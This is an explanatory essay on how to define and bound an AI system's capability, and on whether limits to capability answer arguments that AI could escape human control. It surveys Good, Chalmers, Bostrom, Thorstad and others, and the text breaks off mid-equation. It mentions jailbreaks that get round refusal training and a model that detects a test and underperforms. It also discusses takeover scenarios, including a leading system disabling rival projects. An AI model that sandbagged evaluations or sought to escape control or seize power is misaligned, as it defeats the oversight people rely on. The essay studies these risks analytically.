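# Defining and bounding the capability of a single advanced AI system

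## What capability means and the three kinds of limit

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do when somebody prompts it well, equips it well and gets it to make a real attempt. Most of the systems discussed today run on large language models. Developers train these programs on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Researchers and governments study how much one such system can do partly because they fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control. Disputes about that danger are often about limits, with some people expecting capability to keep rising and others expecting something to stop it. But "limit" can mean a law of nature, a finding from tests or a rule that people make, and an argument that works for one of these may fail for the others.

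### Being able to do something

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a conditional account in which, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They develop this account through an imaginary man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single verdict from Kevin proves little, because he may have guessed correctly or made a mistake in bad light. Even a long run of correct verdicts can mislead. Kevin may have memorised the labels of these vases, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

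Language models raise the same problems. A model can fail a test question because of an unlucky random choice of words, an ambiguous question or a marking program that misreads the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failure as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Success can mislead too. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an early language model that scored well on a test of whether one statement follows from others. Much of its score came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell once researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

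Their full definition deals with all of this. It uses a task X, a large set of test questions for X, and a set of background conditions, which are the prompt, the method for picking words from the model's probabilities, and the surrounding software. A model can do X if, under at least one set of background conditions, it succeeds at X whenever an attempt at X is the best explanation of its output, and this holds reliably across the questions.

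Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test of whether a model is attempting a task, and "attempt" here implies nothing about minds or intentions. The output should change when a part of the question that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when any other part changes. Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, the answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything also gets this sum right, but it still answers 57 after the numbers change, so its success is no evidence that it can add. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, an evaluator discards such outputs and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest.

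The behavioural test's inventors list several gaps in it. In translation, almost every change to the input matters, so evaluators can make few harmless ones. No test of outputs can distinguish two capabilities that produce the same outputs for every input. The inventors suggest that evaluators may have to examine the computation inside the model in such cases.

The phrase in the definition that matters most for limits is "at least one set of background conditions". A single prompt under which a model reliably succeeds shows that it can do the task. To show that it cannot, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt and every arrangement of software, and nobody can try them all. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance, reduces the uncertainty about what a model cannot do but does not remove it.

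"Reliably" also needs a numerical threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers one approach, which is to fix the model's computing budget and consider the probability that it completes each task correctly. If that probability is practically zero, the task is out of the model's reach. If it exceeds some chosen level, the task is within the model's stable capability. In between, the model sometimes succeeds by luck. How high to set that level depends on the purpose. An accountant would not say a program can do tax returns if it got only one in a hundred right. Harding and Sharadin point out that for harmful tasks, even a single success may be too many.

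### Propensity and power

Propensity is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. Chat assistants usually decline to write hate speech, but rarely because they can't. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human ratings, the standard way to teach such refusals, mostly leaves the capability in place and changes how often the model attempts the task. The evidence is that a little further training undoes the effect and cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") get round it.

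Harding and Sharadin raise an awkward case for their own account. If refusal training worked perfectly, no prompt could draw out hate speech, and most people would call the model incapable of it. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin think they can handle this by also requiring that the system have some action practically open to it that would lead to the result. The case matters outside philosophy because developers would like to announce that training has removed a dangerous capability. On this account, they would have to show that neither prompting nor a small amount of retraining brings it back.

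Power is what a system can bring about, given its resources and its opponents. The same chess program can beat a beginner and lose to a stronger program. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) defines terms for the role of resources. A system's affordances are the resources and opportunities available to it, such as internet access. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has, and its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to acquire more. A chatbot in cold storage keeps its absolute capabilities but can't use them. In the paper's example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers itself, but with a web browser it could find a calculator page, so adding them is among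 its reachable capabilities.

Reachable capability comes close to power, but it leaves out opponents, whose reactions can decide the result. A system that is good at finding software flaws can get into a neglected network but not into one whose owners repaired the flaws last week. A system can therefore gain power without gaining capability, for instance when its owner connects it to a bank account or when the people guarding a network go home.

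### Where one system ends

If a model with a browser can add six-digit numbers by passing them to a calculator, whether the ability belongs to the model alone or to the model and its tools together depends on the system boundary, meaning what one counts as part of the single system. Harding and Sharadin's condition about trying does not settle the question, because a model that passes a sum to a calculator is still attempting the sum.

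Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the mathematical function at the core that takes in a list of text fragments and scores every possible next fragment. They treat everything else as background conditions, though they admit that this choice is largely conventional. They suggest counting software as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, or if it grows so elaborate that the combination amounts to a new model. Sharkey and colleagues draw a wider boundary that includes standing instructions, the software that links several model calls together, and any database the model consults. They do so because a model with no skill at cyberattacks may show some once its standing instructions contain the manual for an attack tool, and an auditor who examined only the bare model would miss it.

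A model can become more capable without any change to its weights, the numbers fixed by training, if it is put in a harness. A harness is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The bare model produces a single stretch of text, but in a harness it can work through a task in many steps, keep notes, run a program it wrote, read the error message and correct the mistake.

More computing time lets the model reason at greater length or make more attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is zero, more attempts don't help, but a model that solves a problem one time in a hundred has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Something then has to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. A proof checker or a set of software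 tests can do that, but there is no equivalent for a business plan.

Tools change both what the model can work out and what it can affect. With a browser it can look up facts missing from its training, and with a payment account it can hire people.

Running a thousand copies of a system increases the amount of work done per day but doesn't make any copy more capable. If every copy attempts the same problem once, this is equivalent to one copy making a thousand attempts, except that the answer arrives much sooner. If each copy takes a different problem, the copies resemble a workforce. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. It is harder to determine whether a thousand copies can also do something that no single copy could do in any amount of time,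 and the comparison with repeated attempts doesn't settle this.

The claim "this model can do X" is incomplete unless it specifies the harness, the tools, the amount of computing and the number of copies. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), partly accounts for this. Developers that sign the code must revise their report on a model when their case that its risks are acceptable no longer holds. The code's examples include material changes in capabilities, propensities or affordances that result from extra tools or more computing at the time of use, neither of which alters the weights. Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the measures this requirement refers to, including changes to computing time,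 surrounding software, tools, further training and the wording of prompts. Most of the listed measures also move the system boundary.

### Ceiling, upper estimate and cap

A ceiling is a limit that physics, mathematics or the task itself imposes on every possible system. For example, no car can exceed the speed of light, whoever builds it and however long they take. In noughts and crosses, the task sets the ceiling, because no player can do better than draw against a faultless opponent. A ceiling is the strongest kind of limit, but it may be too high to be useful, as the speed of light is for a traffic engineer.

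An upper estimate is a claim, based on tests, that a particular system cannot exceed a stated amount. Suppose a test driver takes a car to a track and reaches 210 km/h on the best run. The owner now knows that the car can do at least 210. If she says it cannot do more than 220, she is making an upper estimate. Her claim is only as good as her reasons for thinking that the driver got the car close to its top speed, with decent tyres, no headwind and no electronic limiter. It applies only to that car in that condition, and new engine software could make it false. Upper estimates for AI have the same weaknesses, and an AI system might also do badly on purpose. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists, under deception, a model that detects a test and underperforms.

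A cap is a limit that people impose on how capable an AI system may become. Like a speed limit, it can be raised or broken. The European rule that holds mopeds to a design speed of 45 km/h is a closer match, because it limits what the vehicle is built to do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026, proposes a cap of this kind on AI systems far more intelligent than people. A cap is needed only if systems could otherwise exceed it, and setting one does not show that they could. Whoever enforces a cap needs upper estimates of a system's capability.

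Confusing these kinds of limit leads to bad arguments both for and against limits on AI. "AI cannot do original mathematics" could be a claim about every system that anyone will ever build, or only about the best model tested last spring. A better model could make the second claim outdated within months, but that would not show that AI has no limits in mathematics.

### The control threshold

A bend in the road also limits how fast a car can go. On a curve with a radius of 50 metres, and with a friction coefficient of 0.8 between tyres and dry asphalt, a car begins to slide at about 71 km/h. The formula is *v* = √(*μgr*), where *μ* is the friction coefficient, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* the radius. If rain halves the friction, the limit drops to about 50 km/h. It is the same for a car with a top speed of 120 km/h as for one that can reach 300 km/h, and the speed of light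 does not enter the calculation.

The control threshold is the level of capability at which a system could escape human control or take power. It depends on the system's surroundings, as the sliding speed depends on the weather. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. A system with generous permissions would need less capability to do so. The same researchers found that definitions of loss of control differ in how much capability they require. Some authors require a system more intelligent than humans or an outright superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

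The comparison with cars is imperfect because capability, unlike speed, is not a single number. As Sharkey and colleagues note, a "less capable" system may have learned some things that a "more capable" one has not. A real threshold would be a profile of abilities, or perhaps several alternative profiles, and "level" is shorthand for that.

The central question is whether the argument that an AI could become uncontrollably powerful requires capability to have no ceiling, or only a ceiling above the control threshold. If it requires only the second, proving that capability is finite doesn't refute the argument, because the proof would also have to put the ceiling below the threshold. But people who reject the argument may not need so strong a proof. A barrier that a sufficiently intelligent system could eventually get past might still hold for long enough, and a cap below the threshold would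 be enough if everybody kept to it.

Views on this fall into roughly four camps. Some people hold that a finite advantage over humanity is enough for loss of control, whatever the ultimate limits of capability are. Others expect obstacles to stop the growth of capability before any system gets that far. A third group thinks the capability that matters is what many systems, people and institutions can do together, so a single system is the wrong thing to measure. The fourth group wants people to set a limit without waiting to find out where nature or engineering would impose one.

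## The view that a finite advantage over humanity is enough

The best-known argument that machines could leave humanity behind comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, and it makes no claim about unlimited intelligence. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design even better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

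Good's argument starts and ends by comparing machines with people, and a machine can leave people "far behind" by a finite distance. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this condition, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes it in *Superintelligence* (2014).

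Good wrongly expected the machine before the year 2000, but his reasoning does not depend on the date. A more serious gap is that he never says how much better each machine would be than the one before. If the improvements shrink quickly, the series could level off soon after it starts, and most of the lead over humanity would then be the lead his definition already assumes with the word "far".

### Chalmers's three premises

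The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's paragraph as a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
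3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. Both arguments support the possibility of human-level AI much better than they support any particular date for it.

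The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Neither is brain simulation, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning, the method behind today's language models, is extendible on his account, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

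The third premise contains Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

This thesis would give unlimited intelligence if it held for every generation without end. Chalmers doubts that it holds "all the way to infinity" and shows that he doesn't need it to. He restricts it to one type of system and a limited number of generations, say 100. He also sets AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If intelligence grows by 10% each generation, it passes that multiple at the 49th generation, so the conclusion doesn't depend on what happens later.

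He also does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It is enough that some ability makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability, and that other abilities people care about rise with it. Programming might be the first kind of ability and scientific reasoning the second. This version fits better with the point that capability is a profile and not a number, but someone also has to show that the second ability rises with the first.

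### What could stop the series

Chalmers sorts the possible failures into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles affect the self-improvement itself, and he discusses three of them.

Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to bring humans close to that limit. This argument doesn't rule out what he calls a failure of takeoff, in which much higher intelligence is possible but people can't build anything that reaches it. He replies to that objection that people seem able to simulate physical systems, including brains, and then improve on them.

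Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. But he points out that small differences in design ability can have large results. Turing helped to bring about the computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Turing built on the work of many others. Chalmers adds that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

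With a correlation obstacle, self-improvement would continue, but systems might become ever better at programming without becoming better at science, war or making peace. Manifestation obstacles are what Chalmers calls defeaters: disasters, a lack of resources, or a lack of will to continue, among people or machines. He thinks a lack of will is the most likely of these. He allows that people might prevent the development by law or by force, but doubts that they could do so indefinitely.

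Two years after his article appeared, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on it and expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which is the natural part of the argument to challenge. But simple arithmetic shows that the thesis is stronger than the argument needs.

### When shrinking gains are enough

If a system improves by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on forever, its total improvement approaches only about 21%. The total depends on the size of the first gain as well as on the halving. If the first generation doubles capability twice and each later one brings half as many doublings as the last, the total approaches four doublings, or a 16-fold increase.

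Suppose that in both of two cases the first generation brings two doublings of capability, and a system could escape human control once it is 10 times as capable as at the start. In the first case, each later generation brings 70% as many doublings as the one before, and in the second, 30% as many.

| Generation | Doublings so far, at 70% | Capability | Doublings so far, at 30% | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
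| 1 | 2.00 | 4.0 times | 2.00 | 4.0 times |
| 2 | 3.40 | 10.6 times | 2.60 | 6.1 times |
| 3 | 4.38 | 20.8 times | 2.78 | 6.9 times |
| 4 | 5.07 | 33.5 times | 2.83 | 7.1 times |
| Limit | 6.67 | about 100 times | 2.86 | about 7 times |

At 70% the system passes the threshold in the second generation, but at 30% it never does, even though each generation is better than the last. Both processes have a ceiling, and in both each generation brings fewer doublings than the one before, so an observer can't use either fact to tell which case is real.

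If the first generation brings *d* doublings of capability and each later one brings a fraction *r* of the previous number, the total approaches *d*/(1 − *r*). The system can reach a threshold of *T* times its starting capability only if *d*/(1 − *r*) is greater than log₂ *T*. With two doublings in the first generation and a 10-fold threshold, *r* has to exceed about 40%. The threshold matters just as much. If *r* is 70%, a system with the same first generation would pass a 100-fold threshold only in the 16th generation and would never pass a 1,000-fold one.

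All these numbers are invented, and no agreed scale gives "10 times as capable" a meaning. Chalmers argues that almost any measure on which intelligence explodes can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that it no longer shows an explosion. Rescaling would change the numbers in the table but not whether a system ends up able to escape. The example also doesn't specify how long a generation takes, which might be a week or ten years. If generations take equally long, the amount of capability added at 70% grows until the fifth generation and then shrinks, so the process includes only a short period of the accelerating growth that the philosopher David Thorstad disputes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

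The key factor is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky framed the subject this way in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which considers how fast a system's intelligence grows when the system uses it to become more intelligent.

### Bostrom's two levels

AI++ is a level of intelligence, and Chalmers's argument doesn't establish how much power comes with it. Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The lead is relative to everyone else, so it doesn't matter how close the holder is to the limits of physics.

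He gives an example of how a modest lead in time might become decisive. Suppose a project needs a year to take its system from human level to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the crossover point, after which the system itself does most of the work of improvement, and three more months to finish. A rival starts six months later and works at the same pace. The leader finishes in month 12 and the rival reaches the crossover only in month 15, so for three months the leader has a superintelligent system while the rival's is still below the crossover.

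A six-month lead in a strategic technology is ordinary. Bostrom compares the dates at which states acquired six such technologies, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and finds gaps of one to 60 months between the first state and the second. None of these leads gave any state control of the world. A six-month lead is enough in his example because he assumes very rapid progress in the last three months. If the same progress took 30 years, a six-month lead would mean little.

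If the leader's progress levels off at a ceiling, rivals using the same methods will eventually catch up. A finite lead may therefore be temporary, and its holder would have to use it while it lasts. The leader in Bostrom's example does this by disabling the competing projects.

His second concept describes what such a system could do afterwards. A "singleton" is the single highest decision-making power in the world, with no opponents. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a machine. It is "wise" if it is patient and takes enough care to avoid catastrophes that would end its future. A set of capabilities exceeds the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if a wise singleton with those capabilities could colonise and rebuild a large part of the accessible universe.

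Bostrom sets this threshold low. He thinks present-day humanity is already above it and lacks only unity and patience, and he suggests that people with stone axes and fire may have passed it 20,000 years ago. He reasons that a patient agent without opponents can acquire the abilities it lacks one after another, so its starting level hardly matters above a certain minimum. The resources such an agent could eventually gain are also finite. Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range.

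The wise-singleton threshold differs from the control threshold. Humanity could be far above the wise-singleton threshold while every existing AI system remained easy to switch off, because the definition assumes there is no opposition. Bostrom needs both concepts because a decisive strategic advantage removes the opponents, and a modest level of capability is then enough for everything else.

Getting from intelligence to the advantage is the hard part. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help: improving intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and earning money. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, explains that a system has one of these only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. This standard is finite but demanding, and it rises whenever other people get better tools.

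The guide also quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom argues that a slight increase in mental ability gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no comparable power. He writes that a superintelligence might be to people what a person is to a mouse, or what an elephant is to a mouse. Davis leaves open how intelligent machines may become, but disputes how much power that intelligence would give them.

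### How much room there is above human ability

A limit on an AI system's capability is not reassuring if it lies far above human ability. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in the interview transcribed as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, says that only finitely many programs fit into 10⁴⁰ operations, so for any given definition of "best", one of them must be the best. With unlimited computing there would still be an optimal way to behave, but finding it might require simulating every universe the system could be in, which is far too slow for any physical machine. Both points imply that a limit exists, but neither shows that it is close to human ability.

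*The Power of Intelligence*, an online discussion, describes two reasons an AI could have little room to outperform humans at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. On this account, unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill in dealing with the world.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, accept much of this. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the book's online supplement, they grant that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. They deny only that the plateau must lie close to human ability. Biological brains have limits that machines lack, and human intelligence,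 despite its limits, put people on the moon and far ahead of chimpanzees. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one such large gap has existed, but it cannot show that a second lies above humans. Davis would also ask why earlier gaps between animals had so little effect.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) looks for evidence of how much room there is for AI to surpass humans. He starts with the strongest reason to expect a low ceiling, which is that nobody can see far into the future. Small errors in a weather forecast, for example, grow from day to day, and reducing them takes ever more measurements and computing. Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who concludes that this puts a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions.

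Sotala accepts the limit and asks whether people are near it. In a forecasting tournament about world events, the best amateurs, called superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret data. On the tournament's error score, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year and the other participants scored 0.37. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Some spent only a few hours a day forecasting, so Sotala doubts that they weighed vastly more factors than everyone else.

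He then considers the limits of human thinking. According to research he cites, people simulating a situation in their heads can handle about three causal factors and six steps. A machine could handle many more and check the result against events. Brain size is limited by factors unrelated to the value of intelligence, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that brain cells consume. Sotala argues that it would be odd if extra intelligence happened to stop helping at the point set by these limits. A long study of gifted people also suggests that extra intelligence keeps helping. Among the most able 1%, 32% of the top quarter obtained doctorates, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter.

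This evidence supports the view that performance can exceed the ordinary human level, but is less informative about how far. The forecasting results cover questions about the next year or so. For long-range political forecasts, Sotala himself reports a 15-year study in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and a better mind might do no better either. The study of gifted people covers only humans and measures careers, which also depend on money and encouragement. His data therefore don't fully support his conclusion that the limits of prediction hardly restrict AI "in practice".

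But Sotala's second argument doesn't depend on foresight. He agrees with readers who dismiss the fictional mastermind whose plan covers every contingency. A strong chess player can't work out the whole game from the first move either, but beats a weaker player by responding better to each position. A system that learned faster from fewer examples could have the same kind of advantage over human opponents. Outside a game, the size of that advantage depends on how quickly the system can get examples. Sotala expects that recorded text and video could replace much direct experience in social matters, but accepts that physics would probably need new experiments.

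### Where finite advantages turn into omnipotence

Supporters of the finite argument sometimes argue for infinite growth instead. In a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky described a "speed explosion" in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. Once machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so there are infinitely many doublings in four years. The result is infinite because the waiting times shrink while the gains stay the same size. Chalmers notes that the known laws of physics rule this out. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

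Bostrom's version of the slide is less obvious. In his outline of how a machine might take over, he stipulates that it will not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans can see why it would fail. This is a sensible reminder not to underestimate an opponent, but using it to answer every objection to every scenario makes the machine unbeatable by definition, and nobody has to say how large its advantage is. An argument map of the book from a seminar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology includes the similarly sweeping premise that an early superintelligence has the means to bring "any resources on earth" under its control. Such power is still finite, but the premise assumes the outcome that the account of superpowers was supposed to explain.

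Online discussions go further. The forum post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* concedes that no intelligence can override physics, then lists remarkable human feats, such as Magnus Carlsen playing ten games of blindfold chess and the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán running his business from prison. One commenter argues that AI can become "insanely powerful" unless there is some human ability it can never acquire. Another doubts that what people call fundamental laws of physics would bind a superintelligence. Other readers point out that Guzmán had money, a brother outside and guards he could bribe, so his case is evidence about resources at least as much as about intelligence.

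The same goes for an image in *why do people think humans are stupid*, where a medieval lord who has no idea what is going on faces somebody who can make gunpowder. The lord knows far less, but he has soldiers, and if he acts early enough he can have the stranger locked up.

### What the argument requires

With the omnipotence removed, the argument has four premises:

1. The control threshold lies at some finite level of capability.
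2. At least one physically possible system reaches that level, so the ceiling is not below the threshold.
3. At least one finite series of steps leads from present systems to such a system, and at each step somebody or something is able to take the next.
4. Nothing halts that series before it reaches the threshold.

If all four hold, some system will be able to escape control. Whether it would do so depends on its propensities, which Bostrom addresses in separate arguments.

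For the argument to work, the fourth premise must be that at least one path stays open all the way to the threshold. Supporters sometimes claim only that no single obstacle blocks every path. This is weaker and doesn't establish the conclusion, because a different obstacle could block each path. A town can be cut off in this way if a flood closes one road, a landslide another and the army the third.

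Capability is unbounded if, for every level, some possible system exceeds it. If this were true, it would establish the second premise, but so would a single possible system at the threshold. It would not support the third and fourth premises, because a system may be possible even if nobody ever finds a way to build it. A commenter in the forum exchange *Intelligence has no upper limit, instead of diminishing sharply in relative utility* makes a similar point, that there are many intermediate claims between no limit and a limit close to humans.

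The second premise is also the best supported. A critic who denies it has to hold that no physically possible system could outmanoeuvre human institutions, whatever access it had. The argument depends more on the other premises, which have less support. Bostrom and Yudkowsky rely largely on the comparison with other animals to support the first, and Davis disputes that comparison. Chalmers claims only a "prima facie case" for the third and fourth, and the chance of completing the path depends heavily on its length. If each generation has an independent 95% chance of leading to the next sufficient improvement, a path of two generations succeeds about 90% of the time and a path of 16 only about 44%.

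## The view that obstacles stop the process first

Sceptics about runaway AI mostly dispute the third premise, that a series of improvements leads all the way to the control threshold, or the fourth, that nothing would halt it first. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that critics have mostly made their case in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that few scholars have developed it systematically.

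An obstacle can support the sceptical view either by being permanent or by holding for long enough. No safe keeps a burglar out for ever, so testers rate safes by how many minutes they resist an attack with tools. A rating of 30 minutes is good enough if the police arrive in ten. A supporter who shows that an obstacle could eventually give way has refuted the claim that it is permanent, but most sceptics need to show only that it holds for long enough.

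### Thorstad on sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth and end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he questions how fast it would grow after that, and for how long.

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict such growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad finds such claims so implausible initially that a few suggestive considerations can't make them credible. Rapid growth often fades, as it did with world population. A 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, while the forecast he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.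 A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, replies that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the long run, so expecting that growth to continue is not extraordinary. But population growth also looked hyperbolic until it slowed.

Research also tends to get harder over time. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as it had in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

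The commenter on *Summary* answers that the research done by AI systems could grow faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of capability takes *x* times as much research as the one before, and also multiplies the amount of research that AI systems do per month by *y*. Each doubling then takes *x*/*y* times as long as the one before. If *x* is 2, *y* is 3 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 8 months and a little over 5. If *y* is only 1.5, they take 16 and about 21 months.

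In the chip industry, the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, or only some 15% each time, and chipmakers kept up by spending more. AI labour might similarly meet AI's growing need for research, but chipmakers needed factories as well as researchers, so labour alone may not be enough.

The slowest part of a process can limit the speed of the whole. If engineers can't shorten a tenth of a program's running time, the program can run at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Thorstad expects bottlenecks in hardware especially, because people have to mine materials, build factories and generate power. A bottleneck protects people only if it takes effect before the system can escape control. One that allows a tenfold gain in capability doesn't help if a threefold gain is enough to escape.

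Physical constraints are the closest thing to a ceiling on growth in Thorstad's argument. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much power runs through them. But he allows that people may find new resources or methods that get around existing constraints. He expects growth to slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards.

He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. For chess and Go, this result depends on the scale, which is Elo points. Every 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds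 against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Rescaling can therefore make an explosion appear, just as Chalmers points out that it can make one disappear.

Thorstad finds little evidence for the opposing view. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person covers a single moment early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and it confuses skill at design with intelligence. Bostrom's fastest model assumes that improvement gets easier as intelligence rises. Bostrom supports this by citing the steady doubling of chip capacity and assuming that the effort behind it stayed roughly constant, but that effort rose steeply.

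Thorstad says his reasons don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible. He needs to show that obstacles would last long enough to keep growth ordinary. Rival projects and the rest of humanity would then have time to react, and anyone who still predicted catastrophe would have to explain how a less extraordinary system could cause it. The argument from a finite advantage doesn't require an explosion, so his paper doesn't refute it, but the paper does weaken the case for one system getting far ahead of everyone else.

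Another commenter on *Summary* asks why growth would have to be sustained if a few days of it could leave machines in charge. A respondent answers that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. This is a fair defence of the paper's definition, but a short burst could still carry a system past a control threshold only a little above human ability.

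### Benthall on what a system cannot rewrite

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines how self-improvement would work, starting from Bostrom's own formula:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is intelligence, *O* is the effort put into improving the system and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If *O* rises in proportion to *I* and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But *R* may also rise with *I*, because the system makes the easy improvements first and then has to search harder for the next ones. If *O* and *R* both rise linearly with *I*, growth settles to a constant speed.

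Growth at a constant speed has no ceiling. If a system adds its starting level of capability once every year, it is ten times as capable after nine years. With exponential growth at the same initial speed, that takes a little over two years. Benthall's equation removes the explosion, which gives people more time, but the system still eventually passes every finite threshold.

To see whether recalcitrance really would rise, Benthall considers prediction, which hacking, persuasion and many other skills depend on. An ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule:

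P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*)

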